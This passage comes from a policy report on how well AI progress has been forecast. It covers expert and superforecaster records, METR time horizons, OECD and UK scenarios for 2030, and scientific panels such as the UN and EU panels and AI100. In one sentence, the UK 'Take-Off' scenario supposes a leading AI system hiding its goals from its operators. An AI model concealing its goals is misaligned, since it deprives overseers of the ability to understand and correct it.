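| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experts scored better, but this one result does not prove that they were better forecasters. If the true chance in 2022 was 5%, the superforecasters were closer to it, but they would still have scored worse in the one case in twenty where AI won gold. Luck evens out only over many questions, and forecasters then get the best average score by stating the probabilities they believe.

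The yearly State of AI Report lists 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The forecasts had no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell whether 48% is an impressive hit rate for bold predictions or a poor one for safe predictions.

### What the record shows

#### Forecasts that were too slow

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions in 2022. By 2025, 38 of these had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants had given to the four AI results:

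| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to treat the errors in forecasting them as one large mistake about the pace of AI than as four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000, and the experts' at one in 500. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

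LEAP's experts again underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In late summer 2025 they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven such problems, each with a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the upper quarter of experts at 81% and the lower quarter at 30%. In November 2026, thezvi reports in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. An 81% chance spread evenly over the years to 2040 would have meant about a 12% chance in the first 14 months, so the proof came sooner than even the optimists would have expected.

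#### Ajeya Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

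In November METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. Her abandoned forecast was closer to that figure than her revised one. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks are harder, and her revised guess was about tasks like the old ones. Still, it suggests that revising a forecast after a surprise may not improve it. The 12-hour estimate that prompted the revision was very imprecise.

#### AI 2027 and other forecasts that were too fast

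The AI 2027 scenario included enough numerical predictions for its creators to grade. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| AI 2027's description | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
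| $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months ahead |

The 65% depends on how the graders weighted the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. In a reply published by Second Thoughts, a co-author attributes the low grade for AI's help with research mostly to a revised estimate of how much AI was helping at the start, rather than to slower growth since then. By November 2026 the same group judged that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimates for Anthropic are right.

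Other forecasts for 2025 missed in both directions. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, collected predictions from 421 people around the turn of the year (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). The forecasters were about right on benchmarks overall, although they expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and the actual best was 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, and they overestimated how much the public would care about AI, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes.

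Revenue forecasts have also been too high. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for the 2024 essay series of the same name, compares the series' rough projection of about $100 billion in annualised AI revenue with the March 2026 figure, which was $60 billion on the most generous estimate. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

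In these examples, forecasters most often underestimated the pace of progress on mathematical and language tests, but overestimated it for some outcomes that depended on building things, selling them or getting people's attention.

### Why experts get it wrong

The AI Impacts surveys show that wording alone can move a forecast date by decades. The choice of respondents matters nearly as much. AI Digest's respondents used almost the same definition of high-level machine intelligence as AI Impacts, but half of them expected it by 2030, 17 years before the date given by the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest group as largely people early in AI careers, and three-quarters of the group saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The extra year of progress between the two surveys may explain part of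 the gap. A panel that a government picks from one professional community could still be off by a similar amount, in either direction.

Forecasters also tend to stay close to a familiar trend. When LEAP's experts predicted an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours, the record was 1.5 hours and the year had just over eight months left. Doubling every seven months, METR's long-run rate, would give 3.4 hours by year-end. Doubling every 131 days, the rate METR had already published for models since 2023, would give 5.8 hours. The experts' forecast matches the long-run rate, though they may not have extrapolated from it.

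Extending the current trend is often a sensible way to forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that did this, or even one that assumed no change. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. They fail when the rate of progress changes, as it did when reasoning models arrived, which is when governments most need a warning.

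A further problem is that much of the forecasting record consists of benchmark questions, because benchmarks produce a clear result within months. Effects on jobs and public services take years to appear and are harder to judge. Several of the tournament's economic questions, including one on labour-force participation in OECD countries, will not have answers until 2030. A group that predicts test scores well may still be wrong about the economy. Naam argues that AI 2027 greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

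### What a ministry can use

Forecasts of specific measures up to 12 months ahead are good enough to plan with. A testing institute can use them to decide how difficult to make its next set of tasks. It should ask for a range, compare it with a simple extension of the trend, and use the median of many people's answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

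Over one to three years, forecasts are mainly useful for deciding which possibilities to prepare for. Things that experts considered unlikely in 2022 had happened by 2025, so a ministry should not dismiss a serious risk because the median forecaster gives it 5%. Ministries often do not need an exact probability to make a decision. Suppose that replacing vulnerable hospital software early costs €10 million and would prevent €100 million of damage if a feared AI capability arrives. Replacement is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%, so forecasts of 15%, 30% and 65% all support it. If it cost €40 million, the threshold would be 40% and the forecasts would support different decisions, so the ministry would have reason to pay for better evidence.

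Hardly any AI forecasts made more than about three years ahead have been scored against outcomes, and short-term accuracy does not help in choosing whose long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Forecasts for 2030 can still help set the range of outcomes a plan should cover, much as scenarios without probabilities do.

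Forecast dates 10 or more years away depend too much on definitions and question wording for a ministry to schedule anything by them. But the forecasts do show that many informed people think AI could realistically become able to do most office work within the lifetime of a power station or a pension commitment. That is enough reason to check whether such long commitments would still be sound if this happened.

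## Government scenarios for 2030

Nobody has a long record of accurate AI forecasts, so a government planning for 2030 can use scenarios instead of relying on one forecaster. Officials describe several possible futures, assess how a policy would do in each, and look for a version that works in most of them.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) distinguishes deep uncertainty from risk. A car insurer faces risk, because past accidents show what can happen and how often. Under deep uncertainty, even the range of outcomes is unknown. The office argues that more data cannot resolve deep uncertainty. That claim is too strong for AI, since one year of data has ruled out one of the OECD's four scenarios.

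### Two ways to build a scenario

The British method starts with several uncertainties and combines them. The Government Office for Science developed it with help from more than 70 experts for an earlier edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025).

1. The team chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a lot for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well.
2. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
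3. It compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.
4. It wrote a story for each.

The 2026 edition has six uncertainties, because the office now treats job losses separately from AI adoption. The vote in the third step favoured variety, so the number of scenarios in which something happens does not measure how likely it is.

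The OECD's method starts with trends in AI capability. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, interviewed nine technical experts and considered where the trends could lead. They compared each of their four scenarios with the history of another technology.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025: does tasks that take people hours, with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
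| Progress slows | Does clearly defined tasks that take hours or days, while people review important decisions | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many month-long professional tasks on a computer, while people set the direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, though robots mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster and faster |

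Each scenario also has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, AI keeps improving at tasks done on a computer, but robots hardly improve. A transport or social care ministry may learn more from that variant than from the main scenario.

### The OECD's arithmetic

Hobbs and colleagues support their descriptions by projecting the time horizon to the middle of 2030. They start with GPT-5, which could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% success, and with METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. If it accelerates, each takes 10% less time than the one before. If it stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.

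Suppose the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *q* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

*T = d × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)*

The OECD's evidence stops at the end of October 2025, 56 months before the middle of 2030. In the slowing scenario, *d* = 7 and *q* = 1.3, so 1.3ⁿ = 3.4, which gives 4.7 doublings over that period. In the accelerating scenario, *q* = 0.9, so 0.9ⁿ = 0.2, which gives 15.3 doublings. A constant pace of one doubling every 7 months gives 56/7 = 8 doublings.

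| Scenario | Doublings | Growth | 80% time horizon in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 1 | 2 times | 52 minutes |
| Slows | 4.7 | 25 times | 11 hours |
| Continues | 8 | 256 times | 111 hours, almost three working weeks |
| Accelerates | 15.3 | 40,000 times | 17,000 hours, more than eight working years |

The OECD does not print the last figure. It considers the time horizon meaningless beyond a month and writes ">1 month" instead.

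#### One assumed number

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary", but it largely determines the result. The table varies only how much shorter each doubling gets.

| Each doubling shorter by | Growth by mid-2030 | Date at which the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 times | Never |
| 3% | 520 times | 2045 |
| 5% | 1,000 times | 2037 |
| 10% | 40,000 times | August 2031 |
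| 12% | 38 million times | September 2030 |
| 12.5% | Infinite | Mid-2030 |

The infinite values come from the formula. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 7/0.1 = 70 months. No real task is infinitely long, so the formula must fail before August 2031, but it can't be used to predict when. A handful of doublings is also too few to distinguish a 5% reduction from a 10% one, and that difference changes the result by a factor of 40.

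The result also depends on how the rule is worded. If the first doubling is already 10% shorter, at 6.3 months, the same period contains almost 21 doublings and growth is 1.9 million-fold. The OECD's figures fit this reading better, because Hobbs and colleagues write that a constant pace would lead to the same scenario by 2037. At seven months each, 21 doublings would take until about 2037, while 15 would take until 2034.

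The units are also easy to misread. The OECD projects a 50% time horizon of 24 days for software if progress continues, but these are 24-hour days. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than 14 weeks for such a task, so an official who reads "24 days" as about five working weeks underestimates the projection by two-thirds. The text also gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes, while the table behind the projections lists 137. The larger number is probably a slip for 2 hours and 17 minutes, and using it would move the projected dates by less than five months.

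### Whether compute can keep growing

The two faster scenarios require developers to keep increasing their training compute, or to make up for slower growth with better algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues rely on an estimate that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, an increase that would take just under seven years at fourfold growth a year. Such a run would need about 6 gigawatts, almost five times the IT power of Colossus 2. If the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, one site will have that much in about two years. Developers can also split a run between sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Electricity therefore seems more likely to slow growth around 2030 than to stop it earlier. Shortages of chips and data could arise at about the same time or slightly later.

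Money may run out sooner. The compute cost of a frontier training run has risen 2.8-fold a year since 2015, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 170. Investors will pay for that only if better models earn enough.

A slowdown could also come from limits on the compute used to train reasoning models. Developers have been increasing this compute about tenfold a year from a small base. The OECD expected it to reach the limit of all available training compute in 2026 and then to grow only about fourfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and similarly predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure from November 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year, so it does not yet show a slowdown.

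### Britain's five scenarios

The British scenarios cover much more than capability. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties, with 1 and 5 marking the ends of the plausible range for 2030.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
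| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a fall in the value of AI companies hurts growth for a while, and employers give AI little freedom to act. In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of chips, and businesses switch to cheap open-weight models, which criminals and hostile states also use. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the United States and China are in an arms race, and a leading system hides its goals from the people who run it.

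An economic ministry would learn most from comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, people still check most of the work, partly because compute is scarce, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that can be done remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit goes abroad. The OECD's scenarios are based on AI capability, so they cannot distinguish between these two outcomes.

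| | OECD | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Evidence | Up to October 2025 | No stated cut-off, but includes a result from February 2026 |
| What varies | AI capability | Capability and five other uncertainties |
| Slowest case | Capabilities stay at about the 2025 level | AI still improves substantially on 2026 |
| Intended users | Governments in general | British departments first, then other governments, industry and civil society |
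| UK policy | Not treated separately | Left out, so that departments can test their own |

The OECD's and Britain's scenarios are less independent than they look. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British one. The UK AI Security Institute helped to produce the British scenarios, and the OECD interviewed one of its staff as one of nine interviewees. The OECD also thanks the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* for their input, and the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* says the scenarios contributed to that report. Agreement between these documents is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

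### Why neither gives probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain, and their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. Its scenarios also assume that the British government does nothing new, so their probabilities would describe a world that nobody expects. Any scenario with dozens of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so its probability would mean little.

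One argument against this choice is that ministries have to weigh the scenarios anyway. In the earlier hospital software example, a €40 million replacement pays off if the probability of the dangerous capability arriving is above 40%. If the capability arrives only when progress continues or accelerates, an official who treats the scenarios as equally likely gets 50% from the OECD's set and 60% from Britain's. Neither figure is evidence of the real probability, but an official without a better estimate may well use one of them to decide whether to replace the software.

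The scenario reports also include judgements about likelihood. The OECD's experts mostly expected AI in 2030 to resemble the slowing or continuing scenario, which is useful but too vague to score. The British office goes further. It expects AI to become the main source of the country's productivity growth, although AI adds very little to growth in its Slow Burn scenario. It also expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier, although many compete there in its Open Frontier scenario. These forecasts would be more useful if they included numbers.

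A reasonable compromise is to give probabilities for a few short statements that people can check, but not for the stories. British policy has little influence on how fast frontier models improve, so the office could have asked experts how likely each of its three capability trajectories was (slower, continued and much faster progress) without predicting what ministers would do.

### How the scenarios have aged

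Hobbs and colleagues published their paper on 3 February 2026. A few days earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, so the OECD's figure of seven months was already too long for recent models.

By November 2026, METR had reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours, far above the OECD's scenarios. Starting from 137 minutes, the OECD's rules give 7.4 hours for that month if progress slows, 8.3 if it continues and 8.8 if it accelerates. Newer tasks explain some of the difference, but the accelerating scenario reaches only 14 hours even when it starts from METR's later, higher estimate for GPT-5. A plateau at the 2025 level is no longer possible. Even at a constant pace, doubling every 3.6 months from the start, time horizons would grow 48,000-fold over the OECD's 56 months, slightly more than in its accelerating scenario.

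Epoch AI found its clearest evidence of faster progress in mathematics and in programming, where computers can check the results. The OECD's scenarios also cover social skills and robots, and they may still be a fair guide to what AI will be able to do in a care home.

The British report is newer but has a similar problem. It states that time horizons double about every seven months, but also that they rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. In the report's slowest trajectory, AI in 2030 does software tasks that would take an experienced person days. On METR's measure, models reached that point in 2026.

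An annex on changes since the earlier edition shows how the office adjusted. The team wrote that edition in 2023, but the government did not publish it until April 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had changed expectations about open-weight models.

| Earlier scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | The office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively |
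| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | More benefits from open-weight models; capability score down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption score up from 3 to 5, because mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety score down from 4 to 1, with themes from a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| None | Augmented Growth | A new, more favourable future |

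The Government Office for Science sets the bottom of its scale relative to the present, so a score of 1 in 2026 still describes models well ahead of those in use that year. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 therefore does not mean that the office expects weaker AI. Comparisons between the editions should use the descriptions, not the scores. Adding Augmented Growth corrects a deliberate bias, because staff had left out any largely favourable scenario to give policymakers difficult problems to solve.

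### How departments use them

The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they try a policy in every scenario. In the third, they add a shock, such as the failure of a safety check that everyone had relied on.

Suppose a ministry wants to halve its intake of trainee caseworkers because it expects AI to do the junior work soon. In Slow Burn, AI still needs regular help, so cases may pile up. In Transformation Economy, AI does the junior work well, but the ministry still needs experienced staff and is training fewer of them. In Take-Off, the ministry needs few caseworkers of any kind but depends on a system it cannot trust. A smaller cut with a yearly review would work tolerably well in all three scenarios, and the ministry could reverse it.

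The office reports that departments across government have used its scenarios in this way. Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which assumed AI would be highly capable and worked with the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Staff examined what each would mean for patients, the workforce, fairness, and the health and care systems. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and used the answers to revise the scenarios.

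The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, so it could concentrate on whether the health service could put AI to use instead of arguing about the technology. But this assumption also excluded the Open Frontier scenario, in which criminals and hostile states launch frequent cyberattacks with cheap models. Hospitals are an obvious target, so this was a serious omission. The example describes the department's method but does not name a policy that changed as a result, so it is hard to judge what the exercise achieved.

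### Signposts

The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask how they would know which future they were heading for and what they would need to measure, but it does not list indicators with thresholds. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI, it had noted that there were not yet universally agreed metrics for particularly dangerous or helpful characteristics.

Officials who track only the time horizon will be slow to learn which scenario is unfolding. Thirteen months into the OECD's projection, the three scenarios in which the horizon grows differ by less than 20%, far less than METR's margin of error for a single model. After three years, in late 2028, the horizons are 27, 81 and 264 hours, but a ministry then has little time left to act. Officials therefore also need to watch the causes of faster or slower progress. The table lists signposts from the two sets of scenarios.

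| What to watch | Slower progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings of the time horizon | Each takes longer | Each takes about as long | Each takes less time |
| Open-ended work | Skilled people remain better | AI completes month-long projects within limits people set | AI outperforms experts and sets its own plans |
| AI research | AI helps but people lead | AI does much of it, with diminishing returns | AI does all of it, and each generation speeds up the next |
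| Compute | Investment falls or conflict cuts supply | Supply grows, but shortages limit use | Supply grows and rarely holds back use |

At the end of 2026, the signposts support different scenarios. The time horizon is doubling faster than before, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is speeding up research there. But models still fall short of skilled people on open-ended work, as in the slower scenarios. For tasks such as judging a disputed benefit claim, performance on open-ended work matters more to a ministry than the signs of faster progress.

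The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is another signpost, which helps distinguish scenarios with different markets. The British office estimates this delay at about three months, while in Transformation Economy it is around 18 months. A cyber-defence agency could track it with the Epoch Capabilities Index and decide in advance what it will do if the delay falls below, say, two months. Setting the threshold early makes the change harder to dismiss when it comes.

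## Scientific panels and assessments so far

A ministry that wanted to follow every indicator, forecast and scenario described so far would need staff to read reports from dozens of organisations and decide which to believe. Four groups of experts do part of this work for governments. Three write reports, and the fourth, set up under the EU AI Act, mainly advises and warns the European Commission.

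| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel | AI100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military | Advise the AI Office and alert it to risky models | Assess AI's progress and its effects on society |
| Experts | More than 100 | 40 | Up to 60 | 12 |
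| Schedule | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with thematic briefs | When needed | Every five years |
| Support | Secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute | UN secretariat and voluntary donors | European Commission | Stanford University |
| Legal route to company data | None | None | Can ask the Commission to demand it | None |

### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, took about a year. Its contributor list shows a planning phase from February to July 2025, and the report came out on 3 February 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a commentary of the same title by BISI, a British security institute.

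More than 30 countries, the EU and international organisations such as the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report 2026, but independent experts wrote the text. Australia, for example, nominated a research director from its national science agency. The report makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

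It has a narrower scope than the UN panel or AI100, because it covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks. It therefore has room to cover in detail how researchers test models and how well safeguards work. The team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025, one of them on capabilities.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Under the resolution, the panel is to produce a yearly summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed 40 experts to three-year terms. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

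The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members are from Africa. Only a tenth of the panel is American or Chinese, although companies in those two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They had full control over the report's content. The United Nations describes the report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse on every point.

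The panel can still write about American models despite the American vote, because it works from published research. But the vote makes it less likely that the government with the most influence over frontier developers will act on the panel's findings or help it obtain data that companies keep private.

#### Three months and a small staff

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The General Assembly heard a briefing about the panel at an informal meeting on 19 June (United Nations, 2026). The report came out on 1 July, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

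Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN agencies and departments. The editors answered to the panel on content, which gave UN officials less influence over the text. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, contributed money or services. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without these donors, so the panel's future output depends partly on donations.

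At its launch, the full report was available only in English and French, with a summary in all six official UN languages. It is most useful to governments with no testing institute and few technical staff. The panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. American and British officials will find little new in the report about frontier models.

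#### No military AI

The resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain, so the panel left out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military.

The exclusion of military AI is a serious gap. One of the main conclusions of Stanford's AI100 study in November was that military AI had become "a transformative force in active conflicts". Military and civilian uses are also hard to separate in cybersecurity. The UN report describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An army could use that ability as easily as a criminal could, but the panel can discuss only criminal use.

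#### What comes next

The panel may publish thematic briefs between its yearly reports. In July it listed possible subjects: the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. The list did not include the pace of AI capabilities. The panel appears to have published no briefs by early December 2026, although the United Nations had introduced it as a body "designed to move with the technology".

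The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on the web page for its *Preliminary Report* that the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. The July report gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. At those rates, AI would be able to complete tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by the next edition.

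### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act requires the members of its scientific panel to be independent of every AI provider. A Commission regulation from March 2025 limits the panel to 60 members and gives them renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on which models pose a systemic risk and help develop methods for testing them.

The panel's most distinctive power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must identify the provider and give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion. The Commission then decides whether to demand documents, test the model or do nothing. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can also ask the Commission to obtain it.

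As compute thresholds become outdated, the panel's alerts could partly compensate by prompting the Commission to designate a capable model that falls below the Act's threshold. But the panel would first have to notice the model, and public benchmark scores may be the only sign of its capabilities.

An alert concerns a single existing model. The Act does not require the panel to publish regular assessments or to forecast capabilities two years ahead, so a government that wants a forecast needs another source.

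### Stanford's AI100 study

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, began in 2014. A standing committee chaired by Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto commissions a report every five years from a new panel. The third report came out on 10 November 2026 and is 127 pages long, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led the 12 experts who wrote it.

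No government asked for the study, and it has no privileged access to companies. Its strength is continuity, because each panel answers the same 12 questions as the one before. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk in which Wooldridge would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why experts in the field had underestimated how far developers could get by scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Official assessments rarely review old predictions in this way, but it is the only way for readers to learn how much to trust the next set.

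A five-year cycle is far too slow for monitoring. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about 380-fold between editions. The panel itself warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

### The reports read as forecasts

#### The UN panel's three lists

The UN panel sets out its expectations for AI capabilities in three short lists, headed short-term, medium-term and long-term. None of the lists includes dates, probabilities or confidence levels. The table compares the expectations with what was known by the end of 2026.

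| | What the panel expects | Evidence by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Larger models, mainstream use of reasoning models, early agents handling real tasks | The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026 |
| Medium-term | AI that reasons about cause and effect, coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, mature tools for understanding models, established governance frameworks | The EU, South Korea and some American states have binding rules for frontier developers |
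| Long-term | Self-improving agents, exponential acceleration, AI as an economic actor, convergence with quantum computing and biotechnology | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because of its use of AI |

Much of the short-term list was already true when the panel published it. An early form of one long-term item may have arrived within five months, but nobody can say whether the panel was wrong, because "long-term" could mean 2028 or 2050. The medium-term list also mixes technical questions, such as whether AI will reason about cause and effect, with outcomes that depend on the report's own readers, such as whether governance frameworks are established.

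The panel also writes that if the current rate of improvement continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It could have estimated dates for this from figures that were already public. In May 2026, METR had put the best model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If that horizon doubled every four to seven months from 16 hours, it would reach 40 hours, a working week, between October 2026 and February 2027, and about 170 hours, a working month, between summer 2027 and spring 2028. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, from its newer tasks, is closer to the slow end of that forecast.

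The panel also lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. The list omits the future pace of AI capabilities, although forecasters disagree about it by decades and the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement. According to CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, Bengio warned that AI capabilities were moving faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Governments need to know roughly how much faster to act on that warning.

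#### Numbers for the economy

The UN report is much more precise about the economy. It cites cautious estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and others that it will make GDP 5–7% higher. It also describes an extreme scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. The median forecast it gives from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others is 1.2% a year by 2030 for the United States, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly.

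Those last figures have a year and a condition attached, so people can check them against outcomes, but it is unclear what they measure. The 1.2% is described as AI's contribution to productivity in the main text, but as total productivity growth in a footnote. If productivity would have grown by 0.8% a year without AI, the footnote's version leaves only 0.4 percentage points for AI, a third of what the main text suggests. A finance ministry should check the original survey before using the number. It also should not compare the 1.2% directly with "less than 1% over ten years", because growth of 1.2% a year adds up to almost 13% over ten years.

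A more useful finding for planners is that the survey's experts expected very different economies even when they assumed the same AI capabilities. These differences accounted for most of their disagreement.

#### Scenarios and expert forecasts in the Safety Report

The Safety Report instead takes its view of the future from specialists. It uses the OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which describe fairly concretely what AI can do but give no probabilities, and experts' forecasts, which give both dates and probabilities.

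This is more useful to a planner than the UN panel's lists because anyone can check the forecasts later, as with the FrontierMath forecast, which proved too cautious. The disadvantage is that borrowed material comes with its faults, such as the outdated doubling time in the OECD's scenarios, which were published on the same day as the Safety Report.

#### AI100 on the limits of scaling

Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the study's 12 main conclusions, two of which are about the future. The first is that building models with ever more compute and data is running into limits, so progress is shifting towards reasoning and the compute used while a model answers. Constantin adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models. The second is that if the pace of the past five years continues, the next five should surprise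 people just as much.

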